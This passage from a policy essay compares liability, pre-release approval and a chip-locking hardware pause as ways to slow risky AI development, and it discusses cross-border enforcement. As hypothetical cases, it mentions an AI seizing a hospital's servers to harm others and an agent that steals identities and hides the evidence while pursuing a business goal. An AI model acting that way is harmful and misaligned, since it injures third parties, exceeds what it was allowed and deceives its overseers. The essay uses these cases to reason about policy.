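Suppose there is a 0.5% chance each year that an AI takes over a hospital's servers and uses them to do $20m of harm to other people. The expected annual loss is $100,000 for others and $30,000 for the hospital. A security upgrade that removes the risk costs $60,000 a year. The hospital would buy the upgrade if it were liable for the harm to others, but not if it paid only for its own losses.

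Even so, the upgrade may be a poor use of money. If the weakness is in software that 10,000 hospitals bought from the same supplier, they would spend $600m a year protecting themselves from a flaw that the supplier might be able to fix once for $1m. They would also have less to spend on patients. And a hospital that expects to pay for the harm from an attack has a reason to hide it, even though an early warning would help the others.

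Buterin wanted defendants who were more certain to have money, which suggests limiting the rule to owners of large data centres, biological laboratories and similar facilities. These owners can afford specialist staff, and an AI could do exceptional damage with their equipment. For ordinary organisations, it would be cheaper to make software suppliers responsible for providing fixes promptly.

### Is it too early for AI liability?

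In *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, argues that it is too early to rely heavily on liability while people are still working out what to expect of AI. Judges without technical knowledge could shape the technology in ways nobody intended, Frazier argues. Legislators were considering more than 1,000 AI bills, most of them in the states. Frazier doubts that state attorneys general have the expertise to enforce such laws, and notes a shortage of qualified independent auditors. Small developers might not be able to hire lawyers to deal with every state's rules, as large ones could. Companies might also respond with paperwork rather than real safety improvements.

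Frazier wanted Congress to prevent fifty separate state regimes. The House had recently passed a bill with a ten-year moratorium on many state AI rules, but the Senate removed the moratorium in July 2025.

Weil (2025) replied in *The Case for AI Liability* that disagreement about AI's dangers is a reason to use liability. To write a good safety rule, legislators first have to agree roughly how large the risk is and how much to spend on reducing it. Under an approval system, officials have to decide which risks are acceptable. A court can wait until somebody is hurt, then make the company pay for the injury. Developers will therefore pay a great deal if the pessimists are right and little if the optimists are.

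Weil also thinks strict liability largely avoids the problem of fifty different state regimes, because it gives developers the same reason to make their systems safe in every state without telling them which precautions to take. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill that takes this approach. Suppose a user asks an agent to start a profitable internet business, and it steals people's identities and hides the evidence. Under the bill, the victims would not have to identify a precaution the developer failed to take. The developer would be liable if the same conduct by a human would be a tort, and if neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it.

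Some torts depend on what the defendant was thinking. If a jury would infer a certain state of mind from a human's behaviour, the bill lets the jury presume that an AI behaving the same way had that state of mind, unless the developer shows otherwise. Frazier sees this as a significant departure from ordinary negligence, because a developer could be liable despite taking considerable care.

Weil has the stronger argument on compensation, and on harms frequent enough for companies to learn what they cost. Frazier's doubts about judges apply more to negligence, where courts have to decide what careful AI development looks like, than to strict liability. But disagreement about risk is still a problem if the aim is to gain time, because managers who think the pessimists are wrong won't wait. The most optimistic covered company therefore decides when the public gets the capability, however many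 of its rivals hold back.

Waiting for settled norms would not solve this. Companies are releasing new capabilities now, and extra time is worth most while defences are weak.

### Approval and a hardware pause

Under pre-release approval, a company cannot release a model until a public body agrees. An optimistic company would have to wait like the others, at least within one country. Amodei supports giving the government power to block the release and internal use of frontier models that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland agrees but expects disputes over the decisions because the science of measuring AI risk is immature. Weil objects that approval gives a company little reason to keep improving safety afterwards, whereas liability lasts as long as the system can do harm.

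A hardware pause would limit the computing power that every developer needs. Buterin wants governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. New industrial AI chips would contain a lock that stops them running unless three international bodies each sign a permission every week. At least one of the three would have no military ties. The permission would apply to all chips or none, so nobody could secretly exempt an army. Consumer hardware would have no lock.

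Preparing such a pause would take years. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the computing capacity the world adds each quarter doubles every nine months. If that trend continued, the world's total grew at the same rate, and every factory started fitting locks today, half of the world's capacity would have locks in nine months. The share would reach 90% after about 30 months and 99% after five years. Governments could act sooner by ordering registered data centres to shut down, but they would be tempted to exempt their own.

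| | Liability | Pre-release approval | Hardware pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Negligence applies already; strict liability usually needs a new law | Needs a new law and trained staff, then takes effect before each release | Years to prepare, then about a week to take effect |
| Reach | Anyone with assets a court can seize | Companies in one country, possibly including their internal use | All large data centres with locked chips, if the main powers agree |
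| Reversibility | A company can end its own delay at any time | Officials can approve a model later, but cannot recall open weights | The three bodies can restart the chips |
| Cost of a mistaken delay | Mostly one company's profits and its users' benefits | The same for each model refused | Most of the world's AI services, including useful ones |

Of the three measures, liability is the easiest to start and would do the least harm if it proved to be a mistake, but it is also the least able to slow a determined or optimistic developer. A hardware pause could gain the most time, but Buterin intends it for emergencies, and even a short one would interrupt medical research and the AI tools that defenders use.

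Some people want far more time than liability could provide. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project would slow research enough to delay superintelligence until 2040. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. His plan is to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one. If the negotiations failed and China raced ahead, the plan would have America resume as slowly as it could without losing.

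### Harm across borders

If only one country adopts strict liability, developers may move to another, a limit that Weil says applies to most kinds of national AI regulation. A company leaving the United States could open an office abroad within weeks, but it would struggle to find enough chips there. Bogaart and colleagues report that the United States has received 72% of the world's new AI computing capacity since 2022, and China about 10%. Even after moving, the company would still be liable for harm to Americans as long as it kept customers, data centres or bank accounts in the United States.

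A foreign developer with none of these is the harder problem. Weil suggests treaties under which each country's courts enforce the other's judgments. A 2019 Hague convention does this for many civil cases, but it would not help much here. For injuries outside a contract, it mainly covers death, physical injury and damage to tangible property, and only if the act that directly caused the harm happened in the country whose court gave the judgment. If a developer in China trained and published a model there, an American judgment over stolen data in Ohio would probably fail both conditions. The convention also lets courts refuse to enforce punitive damages, which Weil would use to make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe.

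Victims can find cross-border claims too difficult to pursue even when the defendant is a large, well-known company. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely connected him with a foreign bribery scandal. The claim, which did not go ahead, raised questions about which country's courts would hear it and which country's law would apply. People in countries with weak courts and few insurers would have even less chance of compensation, so a developer would have less reason to delay a release there and could test a risky system on them first.

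The same work compares AI with financial crises, which have sometimes pushed rival governments into cooperating quickly because inaction was so obviously harmful. A treaty on AI damages might follow a serious international incident for the same reason, but by then the capability that caused the incident would already be available.

### Handing over to regulators

If liability is a stopgap, somebody has to decide when it ends or changes. Van der Merwe and colleagues would keep it after regulation begins. Regulators can fall behind the technology, and an industry can lobby one agency more easily than the courts of many states. Courts usually treat breaking a safety rule as strong evidence of negligence, so a company that ignores the regulator risks having to compensate victims as well as pay a fine. Following the rules is not normally a complete defence unless the legislature makes it one.

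Companies will often ask for that protection in return for accepting regulation. The timing matters a great deal, because the protection could take effect before the regulation does. If Congress ended strict liability at once but gave a new agency 18 months to start work, developers would have less reason to wait during those months than before, and no regulator could make them wait.

Congress could avoid this by ending strict liability only when the replacement is working. For a hacking model, the condition might be that a trained agency has begun testing and that suppliers of essential software can deliver urgent fixes within a few days. Developers would then gain by helping to meet the condition sooner, for instance by paying for repairs or lending engineers to the agency. They would also have a reason to press for a weak test, so someone other than the developers and the agency should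 decide whether the condition has been met.
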